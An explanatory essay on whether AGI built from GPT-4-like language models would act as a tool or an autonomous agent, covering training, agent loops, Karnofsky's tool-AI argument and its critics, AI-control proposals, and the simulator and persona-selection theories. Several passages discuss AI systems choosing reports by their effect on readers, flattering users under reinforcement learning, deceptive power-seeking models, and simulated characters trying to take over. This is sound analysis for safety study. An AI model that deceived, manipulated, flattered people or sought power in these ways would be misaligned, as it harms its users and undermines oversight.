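# Would an AGI built from GPT-4-like models be a tool or an autonomous agent, and how dangerous would it be?

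## How a GPT-4-like model works, and what "tool" and "agent" mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a well-known example. Most chatbots and AI programming assistants run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks, though definitions differ on whether it must also act autonomously.

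Researchers disagree about whether an AGI built from GPT-4-like models would be a tool or an agent. Some expect a tool that would answer questions and draft plans, leaving people to decide what to do with them. Others expect an agent, which would choose and carry out actions towards a goal and adjust to what happens. Still others expect people to build a tool and soon turn it into an agent. The difference affects how dangerous the AGI would be, since an agent might do harm that nobody asked for. Much of the dispute is about what training puts into a model and what the software around the model adds.

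### Next-token training

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token training (also known as pre-training), developers run a very large body of text through the model. At each position the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training software checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, adds up the misses:

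loss = − Σ log p(next token | text so far)

Suppose the training text contains "The train leaves at noon" and the model has processed "The train". It gives "leaves" a probability of 0.25, then "at" 0.8, then "noon" 0.05. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 1.39 + 0.22 + 3.00 = 4.61. Most of it comes from "noon", which the model rated as unlikely. The software then calculates how to adjust the model's weights (the learned numbers that set the strength of connections in the network) to lower the loss, and changes each one slightly. If the probability of "noon" rises to 0.10 and the others stay the same, the loss falls to 3.91.

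Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The formula contains no term for truth, usefulness, or any state of the world that the model should bring about. Even so, predicting text well seems to take a lot of ability. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) traces its exam results mainly to next-token training, because the base model and the finished model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the company withheld the model's size, data and training method. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with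 at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing power and c is the loss that remains however much computing power is used. Regularities like this gave people reason to think that more of the same training would yield far more capable models, although particular skills were harder to predict than the loss.

To produce text from the model's probabilities, a separate rule picks each token, either by always taking the likeliest one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting controls how often the random draw picks less likely tokens. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the samples people see. Lin points out that the familiar cautious "assistant voice" comes partly from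 such settings and from the instructions a company places ahead of each conversation.

### What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change

A base model continues text. If the text is a question, a plausible continuation may be more questions, as on an exam paper. To get answers, developers first train the model further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning.

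The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives scores for them, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. ChatGPT's scores came indirectly from people. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Pretrained Foundation Models* (2023) describes the method, human labellers rank several outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) on those rankings, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. For mathematics and programming, developers can often skip the human judges because software can check the answer or run the code.

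Next-token training teaches the model to predict the next token in existing text. Reinforcement learning instead scores text the model itself produced and makes high-scoring sequences more likely, whether or not a person would have written them. So the description "it only predicts what a human would write next" fits a base model fairly well but a heavily reinforced model rather badly. GPT-4 showed a small sign of this. OpenAI found that the base model's confidence on a set of test questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match became much worse after the later training.

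Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin argues that this later training is not a removable layer over a neutral core. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers, separate from the model, interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. But part of the censorship is in the weights, and outside groups had to retrain or edit the model to reduce it. They preserved most of its reasoning ability, which shows that the trained-in behaviour was part of the model but could still be changed.

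### Why the weights stay frozen in use

When someone uses a finished model, the computation runs in one direction, from the text to the probabilities. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights, because it includes neither a correct next token or score to learn from nor the further calculation of how each weight should move. Developers also have a practical reason to leave the weights alone. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers alternate between tuning a model and testing it until it meets their specifications. If the model kept changing afterwards, it would no longer be the one the developers had tested.

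OpenAI says GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience", and its knowledge mostly stopped at September 2021. Companies release updated versions, but make the updates in separate rounds of training.

How, then, can a chatbot recall something from last week? Lin separates three places where information can sit:

- the weights, which hold a compressed and lossy residue of the training data;
- the context, which is the text the model can read at one time and which serves as working memory;
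- external stores, such as logs, user profiles and databases, from which the surrounding software copies passages into the context.

When a travel assistant "remembers" that a customer dislikes night trains, it is usually because a note about it has been added to the model's context. The customer's messages have not changed the model's weights. Researchers are working on ways for models to learn lastingly during use, and whether autonomy requires this is one of the main points of dispute.

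### The agent loop

Turning a text generator into something that acts takes only a small change, mostly outside the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), explains in detail how this works in Codex, the company's programming agent. The same procedure works equally well for booking a trip. Suppose a user asks for a train from Paris to Milan on Friday for under €100.

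1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the functions available (search timetables, buy a ticket) and the user's request.
2. The model produces tokens. These form either a message to the user or a "tool call", which is a piece of text in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs. Here it is a call to search for Friday trains from Paris to Milan.
3. The software runs the search and adds the result to the end of the prompt. The only direct train costs €140.
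4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model. This time the output is a search for routes with a change in Turin, and one of them costs €89.
5. After another pass, the output is a call to buy that ticket. The software executes it and the user's money is gone.
6. The model produces an ordinary message, saying that the trip is booked. With no further call to execute, the loop stops.

Now change step 5. The software puts the proposed purchase on the screen and waits for the user to click. The weights are the same and so are the tokens the model produced, yet in one product a person buys the ticket and in the other a machine does. This is roughly the line between tool and agent that the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky drew well before GPT-4 existed. A tool AI gives information or proposals and leaves action to people. (The functions that an agent calls also go by the name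 "tools", which is unfortunate. An AI that uses tools in this sense is usually an agent.)

Codex sends the whole history again with every request, and when the history nears the context limit, the software replaces it with a shorter version. The goal of reaching Milan for under €100 therefore lasts through the task largely because it stays in the text sent to the model. Training may have added tendencies, such as trying again after a failed search, but it did not store the goal of reaching Milan in the weights.

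Lin distinguishes a model's training objective from the deployed system that uses the model. Each call to the model is next-token prediction, but inside a loop those predictions can work as a rule for choosing actions. He cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, where models without such access scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The result shows how much ability can come from the system around a model. It does not show that adding a loop makes any model a good agent, since an agent must also recover from its errors over many steps, and a question-answering test requires little of this.

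### Competence, agency and three senses of autonomy

Definitions of "agent" vary widely. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale that reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A definition between these two requires a system to have a goal and to choose its actions in pursuit of it.

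Lin also warns against inferring agency from competence. If a model writes an excellent travel plan, that is evidence about the range of tasks it can do, but not that it wants anyone to travel. He would reserve words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. This seems right as a rule of evidence, but he goes further by stating that current models lack unified beliefs or intentions. Yet he concedes at the end of the paper that his framework does not settle whether they have agency. It is safer to rely on that concession, because the question needs experiments and his paper is conceptual.

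"Autonomy" causes more trouble than either word, because people use it for at least three things.

The plainest sense of autonomy is acting without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this definition autonomy is a design choice, and it need not match capability. A program that can only run a calculator, but works all day unsupervised, has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult someone before each action. Companies can also change an agent's autonomy quickly. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made an automated check, instead of the user's approval, the default for many users of its programming agent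 Claude Code, after finding that users approved 97% of requests anyway (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Choosing subgoals is different from acting without permission. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The model itself chose to search for a route through Turin, a subgoal the user never mentioned. An agent can choose every subgoal and still need permission for every purchase, while a fixed workflow can run all night without needing any permission.

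In the strongest sense, an agent has goals of its own, and this is the sense most people have in mind when they worry about AI escaping control. In its discussion of deceptive models, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether a system has an internal objective that persists when the prompt and the testing conditions change. The booking agent fails this test because it would stop looking for trains to Milan if the request were deleted from its context. The paper also suggests that establishing this kind of agency may require a system to learn by interacting with the physical world, though it grants that such interaction might not produce an objective by itself.

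Evidence for autonomy in one of these senses is weak evidence for the others. If an agent runs for three days without human input, we learn that its developers allowed it to and that it can keep a task going, but not where its goals came from.

### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

GPT-4 is now an old model, and training methods have changed. From 2018 to 2023, developers scaled up next-token training, by a factor of about a million between OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Since then, they have put much more effort into training base models further with reinforcement learning.

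How much more is hard to say exactly, because the leading companies publish little about their training. In one pipeline that researchers measured, reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the computing power, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) predicts that the share will grow as models produce longer reasoning and longer chains of actions. In the experiments on small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as the total computing budget grew. The evidence on the largest developers is mostly reporting about money. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise.

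Companies now also sell their leading models as agents. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest models of late 2026, advertises engineering work that runs for days and a lead agent that can coordinate more than a thousand others. These claims describe the company's own tests. Use of agents has grown too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, had more than doubled since late 2025. But according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study in early 2026 found that agents were common in software development and rare almost everywhere else.

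"GPT-4-like models" can therefore mean, strictly, models whose abilities come mainly from next-token training, as GPT-4's did, or, more loosely, whatever the leading companies now build on that base. A claim that is true of the 2023 training method, such as that nothing in training rewards the model for getting results, may be false of the newer one.

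## The view that a general AI can be a tool

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for building a general AI as a tool in 2012, without language models in mind. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which people had repeatedly asked to assess the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of AGI. The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a single measure of how good an outcome is, and to maximize it. The institute thought that if this measure differed even slightly from what people want, the result would probably be a catastrophe, so it hoped to work out how to specify a "Friendly" one.

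Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on an AGI built to maximise a "Friendly" measure, even if a hundred experts had checked the design. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AGI, one that works as a tool.

### Compute the best action, then display it or execute it

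Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he does, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can follow, change or ignore. He argued that tools and agents in general both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. In his view, programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it.

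A year earlier he had written the idea out as a short program, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In simplified form, the program that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed runs like this:

```
utility = build_utility(the user's request)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = utility(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far: remember this action
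report(remembered action)
```

Suppose a driver wants to reach an airport soon and dislikes paying tolls. The first line turns that request into a formula, perhaps one in which a euro counts as much as two minutes:

score = −(minutes on the road) − 2 × (toll in euros)

The program then predicts the time and toll for three routes and scores them.

| Route | Predicted time | Toll | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
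| Motorway | 50 minutes | €6 | −62 |
| Ring road | 58 minutes | none | −58 |
| Village road | 75 minutes | none | −75 |

The loop tries the motorway and stores it, replaces it with the ring road, and then rejects the village road. The last line displays the ring road and shows that the motorway would save eight minutes for €6. The driver is late for a flight and tells the program to ignore tolls. The scores become −50, −58 and −75, and the motorway wins. Now suppose the program runs in a self-driving car, and the only change is that its last line is "execute" instead of "report". The car sets off along the ring road before the driver can mention the flight.

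An AGI would need to consider far more kinds of action, but Karnofsky thought the structure could stay the same. Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

He concluded from this structure that the program has no reason to trick the user. It looks for a maximum inside the loop, but no line instructs it to make the winning outcome happen. It might misread the request and rank a bad route first, but that would be an ordinary error. For the same reason, he distinguished his tool, which has no aims, from a "boxed" AI, which is an agent that has its own aims and that people confine and question. A tool could also help people examine and test designs for an agent before they ran one.

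Karnofsky had already heard several objections. One was that an AGI would probably come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program would end up as an agent. He answered that the program could stop after a set number of rewrites, and the result would be another tool. Another objection was that a program short of data might do something dangerous to get more. He proposed giving it a short list of safe queries and having it recommend anything further to its users. Some people also told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He didn't rule this out, but replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

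In the emails, Karnofsky called his imagined program "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, but he thought it safe with well-meaning users who let other people place checks on them. Tallinn worried about how easily someone could attach a simple master program with its own goal, such as one that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." So they roughly agreed that this kind of program would remain a tool only as long as people didn't turn it into an agent.

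### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in 2012. He allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but he thought the short program hid nearly all the difficulty. It relied on four components that nobody knew how to build:

- something that grasps what the user wants;
- a model of the world good enough to predict what an action would lead to;
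- a planner that finds good actions without trying them all;
- something that explains the chosen plan to the user.

No computer can go through "each possible action", so the planner needs shortcuts. Even a route finder skips most routes, and a fast one may return a route that is only close to the best. The answer to a request like "cure this disease" would depend on both the utility function and which answers the search method finds easily. A user who had checked every term of the utility function would still not know what sort of plan to expect.

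Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube as an illustration. Researchers needed decades of mathematics and purpose-built software to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner able to improve on such work would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is very different from looking up a route.

He thought the explainer was no easier. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure a cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted, so the user has to either trust the answer or discard it.

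One obvious fix, making the program choose its reports with the reader in mind, can go wrong. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a forum commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that there is none, that the patient will die soon, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction came true, so the report scores very well. The program has no malice and only displays text, but it causes harm because it picks the text by its results.

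Other scoring rules have their own problems. If the program picks reports by how good the eventual outcome is, it can choose a useful falsehood over the truth. If it picks them by how happy people end up, it may steer people towards drugs.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents* (2012), arguing that nearly the whole safety problem shifts to the tool's summary of its plan. A real plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and the user could judge it only through the tool's description. He also noticed a selection effect. A plan that begins with a series of murders would fail if people had to carry it out, because they would stop after the first or second. The plans that work are therefore the ones people will not want to stop, at least until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent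 tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent.

Much of this depends on whether the program's score includes the report's effect on its reader. Karnofsky's program scores only the actions, each as if someone had carried it out, and then reports in a fixed format, as on a map. Yudkowsky and Armstrong are right that a fixed format won't work for a plan with ten thousand steps, so something must select what to tell the user. But that selection is dangerous mainly when the program compares reports by what happens after someone reads them. If the program had to predict what would happen to a patient who never saw the report, any despair the report caused could not help make the prediction correct. It is less clear whether anyone can specify such a rule for a very capable planner, and Armstrong warned that reasoning about worlds in which people act differently was itself an unsolved problem.

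Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally advises people rather than acting on its own. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, a car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People take themselves out of a process when their input isn't worth the time and effort it takes. That seems a better generalisation than Karnofsky's, since he had mostly looked at programs that people use at a screen.

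### Barak's intelligence forklift

GPT-4 gave supporters of the tool view a real system to cite. Soon after its release, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared intelligence with physical strength in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), questioning the assumption that more intelligence brings more agency. People tend to assume this because the two rose together in human evolution. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg load for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. If strength means what someone can get done, it belongs to the driver and the machine together, with the machine lifting the load and the driver deciding where it goes.

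His case for treating GPTs in the same way starts from the fact that developers spend the vast majority of their computing power on next-token training. A great many problems are special cases of continuing a text, since one can write down the question and ask for what follows. A model could therefore become an extremely good general problem-solver by getting better at prediction, without acquiring aims of its own. Whoever used the model could then draw on that ability.

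Barak accepts that the user may itself be an AI, perhaps one made from the same model by further training or prompting. He expects agents to exist, but expects most of their intelligence to come from a component that other agents can also use. If so, it would be hard for one agent to get far ahead of the rest, and many actors with competing goals would be more likely than a single dominant AI. He adds that such a world would be different but "might not be safer".

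The premise about computing power has weakened since 2023. In discussion of his essay, Barak estimated that the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing power in a trading agent built on GPT-4. Reinforcement learning has taken a larger share since then, though prediction still accounted for most of the computing power in the pipeline that researchers measured. A more serious problem is that a component's share of computing power is weak evidence of how much it controls the system. Steering uses a tiny part of a forklift's energy but determines where the load ends up, and a short period of reinforcement learning could likewise do much to determine what a model uses its abilities for. Barak's argument makes it plausible that prediction can supply most of the ability of a general AI, but gives much less reason to think that the finished system will have no goals.

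His conclusion about many actors also depends on who can use the strongest models. It holds if several developers have models of similar strength, or if the leading developer sells access to its best one. If one company kept a far stronger model to itself, it alone would have a tool that powerful.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more capable and more profitable than tools. Barak answers that the two will specialise, with large predictors doing most of the intellectual work inside agents.

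### AI as normal technology

The most influential recent version of the tool view depends little on how a model works internally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They don't think keeping control will require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

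Their definition of "tool" is broader than Karnofsky's. A program that buys train tickets by itself is an agent on his definition, but it can count as a tool on theirs if people and organisations keep control of it. His definition requires a person to approve every action, a safeguard they reject. They argue that in most settings, either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the product loses to a less careful competitor. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent approved the vast majority of requests, which fits the first of these predictions.

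Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose controls drawn largely from engineering and computer security. These include audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, automatic cut-offs, access only to what the task requires, and actions that people can reverse. The ticket-buying program, for example, might have a payment card with a €100 limit and buy only refundable fares, while an employee reviews a sample of its purchases. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that such control will make up a growing share of human work. They expect market forces to bring about most of this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

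They are confident because they do not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They offer two predictions that would test this. The first is that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and the second is that it will not do much better than them at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the second prediction is wrong, the tool view is again open to Armstrong's worry, because a person who reads a persuasive summary and approves it is not much of a safeguard. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they present their view as a median expectation rather than a certainty.

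The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes that control is enough without alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what its developers or users intend. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to exceed any limit the argument for control relies on.

The same reply also raises a more immediate objection, about adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and notes that this use mostly bypassed the institutions they work for. Audits and access limits protect patients only where a hospital has put them in place. ChatGPT is a tool in Karnofsky's sense here, because the doctor still decides on the treatment, and the risk comes from advice that nobody else has checked.

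By November 2026, writers in the same school of thought had turned to other questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that advanced AI is a transformative technology with great potential benefits, and that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society more than progress in capabilities will. They also argue that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. Finally, they hold that alignment is only one defence among many, and that resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and attacks, should become central.

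None of the four theses states that people will remain in control of AI. They are compatible with the 2025 claim but would still make sense if control sometimes failed, and the risk of such failures is part of the reason for wanting resilience. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. Barak's many-actors conclusion requires this wide availability, which also means that one company's careful controls will not cover everyone with a capable model.

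This school also does not assume that AI will help human workers by default. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that researchers and companies can direct AI towards extending what people do, but that economic incentives and the culture of computer science currently encourage replacing them.

### Which premises hold for a language model

Karnofsky's program scores every action and keeps the best. A GPT-4-like model has no scoring loop in its code and generates its answer one token at a time. Training may have produced something inside the network that works like a comparison of options, and many newer models write out several options before choosing one, but no programmer can identify a line of code where the scoring ends.

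Even so, programmers can choose whether the software carries out an action or only displays it, as with the train ticket that it either buys or shows on the screen for approval. This part of Karnofsky's argument holds up well, and it may even be easier to apply than he expected, because developers can add a request for approval without understanding how the model arrived at its answer.

The transparency he hoped for does not carry over to language models. His user could see the rejected routes, their scores and the reasons for those scores. A language model's probabilities are also scores, but they measure how well a token continues the text, as adjusted by later training. Suppose a model gives "motorway" a probability of 0.7 and "ring" 0.2. The gap could reflect travel times, or just that people write about motorways more often. The driver can ask for a ranked table of routes, but the model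 will generate that table as more text, and it may not show what produced the first answer. Telling the model to ignore tolls will usually work, but there is no visible formula in which the driver can check that the toll has been removed.

Whether a model is rewarded for misleading people depends on its training. A base model's next-token loss is not affected by what a reader does afterwards, so the model fits Karnofsky's description fairly well, although it may reproduce misleading text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning from human rankings can reward misleading answers, because people may prefer an answer that is flattering or sounds confident.

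This is a mild form of what Yudkowsky and Armstrong feared, that reports would be selected according to how the reader reacts to them. It is mild because the selection happens during training and the raters judge a text without living through its consequences. But it affects even a chatbot that can only answer, so taking away an AI's power to act does not solve the problem.

Progress on Yudkowsky's four missing components has been uneven. Language models now infer what people mean by everyday requests well enough that this component no longer looks mysterious, though a vague request still leaves a lot unsaid. They also predict and plan usefully, although nobody wrote a world model or a planner by hand.

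The explainer remains the weak point, because a model can produce a fluent explanation even when it is wrong. In some fields the user can check the output without relying on the explanation. Software can check a formal proof, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers already use formal verification on AI-written code. A laboratory can test whether Yudkowsky's protein folds as predicted before any patient receives it. A plan to reform a hospital or end a war can't be tested this way, so the person who must approve it may have little to go on except the model's explanation.

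## The view that a text predictor is neither a tool nor an agent

Karnofsky's planner and the agents he worried about both choose by comparing outcomes, whereas a base model only continues text. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that models like GPT-3 therefore fit none of the existing categories, and called them "simulators".

janus compared such a model to the laws of physics. The laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but nobody thinks that physics wants to pass. In the same way, the model is a rule for how text goes on, and the people who appear in the text can have goals that the rule lacks. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar remark soon after the release of GPT-3, which he compared to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

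### One model, two characters

Suppose someone gives a base model the opening of a scientist's notes:

> 14 March. The yeast in flask B grew half as fast as the yeast in flask A. Both had the same sugar, so tomorrow I will

A likely continuation is "swap their places in the incubator and measure again". Now the same model, with the same weights, gets the opening of a diary:

> 14 March. Marta still trusts me with the accounts. The auditor comes on Friday, so tomorrow I will

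This time a likely continuation is "take the invoices home and tell Marta that the auditor asked for them". Both continuations contain a plan. To predict the second one well, the model needs some representation of what the schemer wants, what Marta believes and how much time is left.

But the model continues the plan only as long as the text supports it. If the next line reads "Teacher's comment: good use of suspense", the model shifts to predicting what a teacher would write and stops simulating the schemer. If the story switches to the auditor, the same model generates a plan to catch the schemer. janus concluded that a good predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability.

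The example is invented, but real base models do this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference, and he writes a lukewarm one because he secretly wants the job himself.

### Why "agent", "oracle" and "tool" fit badly

An agent has some goal that explains its behaviour across situations, but no single goal explains both the schemer and the auditor. janus thought that treating text prediction as the model's goal gave the wrong expectations. An agent that cared about predicting text should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off, and next-token training does not reward any of that.

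In the older literature on AI risk, an oracle is a system built to give true answers, whereas a base model gives likely ones. janus relayed a story about a user who told GPT-3 to simulate a super-smart version of itself and immediately got the correct answer. The model had the ability, but an ordinary question prompts the sort of answer that usually follows such a question.

A tool, in janus's sense, is a system optimised for one particular task, as Google Maps is for finding routes. People used GPT-3 to draft emails, but nobody had optimised it for that. A base model whose text only appears on a screen is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but unlike the program he described, it doesn't look for the best answer to a request. If someone types in the first half of a bad business plan, the model will probably write a bad second half.

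The word "simulator" has also misled people. Critics took it to mean that the network replays the process that produced the text, and they had a good counterexample. Some web pages show a hash (a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse) followed by the original text. The writer started with the original and computed the hash, but the model has to predict the original from the hash, which is much harder. Defenders answered that "simulation" describes only the process of generating text, not what happens inside the network. That seems the better reading, but the counterexample is still useful because it shows that prediction can require more ability than any of the people whose text the model learned from had.

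### Why fixed text gives no reward for steering the world

The argument that next-token training doesn't reward changing the world to make it more predictable goes as follows.

1. The training text exists before the model processes it.
2. At each position, the software gives the model the true text so far, and not the model's own earlier guesses.
3. The loss at that position depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next.
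4. A different prediction would therefore leave all the later text as it was, and no easier to predict.

Some numbers help here. Suppose half the diaries in the training data continue with "Nothing happened", after which the rest is easy to predict and adds a loss of 0.1. The other half continue with "A stranger called", and the rest adds 3.0. If the model gives the dull opening a probability of q, and the other opening the remaining 1 − q, the average loss is

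loss = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) + ½(0.1) + ½(3.0)

The last two terms add up to 1.55 for any value of q. The total is lowest, at 2.24, when q = 0.5. A model that favoured dull diaries, with q = 0.9, would have a loss of 2.75, and training would push q back towards 0.5.

Suppose instead that the model writes the diaries itself, and training rewards it when the rest of the diary is easy to predict. The later loss is then 0.1q + 3.0(1 − q), which falls from 1.55 to 0.39 as q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so training favors writing dull diaries.

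Caspar Oesterheld described a toy model with the same structure in a comment on a later essay, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. In that essay, janus (2023) calls next-token training "consequence-blind", meaning that the model gets no reward for changing the text to come. The model still prepares for that text. Predicting a chess move can require working out the replies to it. Training also adjusts the computation at early positions so that it helps with later ones, which is why a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving the tower's location before any token depends on it.

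The argument assumes that the training text is independent of the model's output. That was nearly true for GPT-3, but it is less true now that models write a good deal of the web, including pages that later models train on. janus thought the effect of this on a model was unclear. The argument also assumes that next-token loss is the only training signal, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

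Finally, it assumes that the network has become the pure predictor that the loss describes. Many different networks could predict the training text equally well. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list candidates that range from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They believe that prediction is the easiest goal to instil because it is so simple, and that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would. The first claim is a judgement about what training tends to produce, and the four steps don't prove it. The steps also don't cover what happens after training, when people read a prediction and act on it.

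### What there is to fear from a pure simulator

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about janus's idea, asked whether we should worry if future superintelligences looked like GPT. One of the answers he considered was that they won't, which would make the question irrelevant.

A simulated agent can itself be dangerous. A superintelligence trained to simulate Darth Vader would probably harm whoever trained it, as he noted, but a well-meant character could also go wrong. One trained to be helpful might try to take over the world in order to help more people, including people who don't want help. In the diary example, if software carries out the text as commands, the schemer's next line becomes a real email to Marta, whether or not the weights contain any lasting wish to deceive her.

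A user might also create an agent without meaning to. In Alexander's example, a user asks for the best way to obtain paperclips. A literal answer would be whatever an agent devoted to paperclips would do, and it might take the form of code that creates such an agent when the user runs it.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a less exotic version, in which someone who asks for a brilliant research paper from the future may unknowingly get a prediction of what an AI, perhaps a malign one, would write. They suggest wording the prompt so that a human author is more likely. This has limits, because the prompt determines what the document contains but not whether it is true. For example, a heading can name a careful scientist even if someone else wrote the page.

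Alexander wasn't sure the simulator idea added much beyond thinking about agents directly. He suspected that the proposal to use a simulator to guard against agents repeated the old argument about tool AI. But the idea did change his mind about ChatGPT. He had assumed that training from human feedback turned the simulator into something else, such as an oracle. He came to think it was still a simulator, now trained to play a single character, the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant.

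### What further training does to the characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea into a theory, the persona selection model. On this account, next-token training teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The theory predicts that further training on a new behaviour will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would behave that way.

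This explains an otherwise odd result. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This mostly didn't happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, but someone who writes them on request is just following instructions.

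There is also fairly direct evidence that the characters draw on next-token training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. Patterns extracted early in next-token training could still strengthen or weaken the same traits in the finished model.

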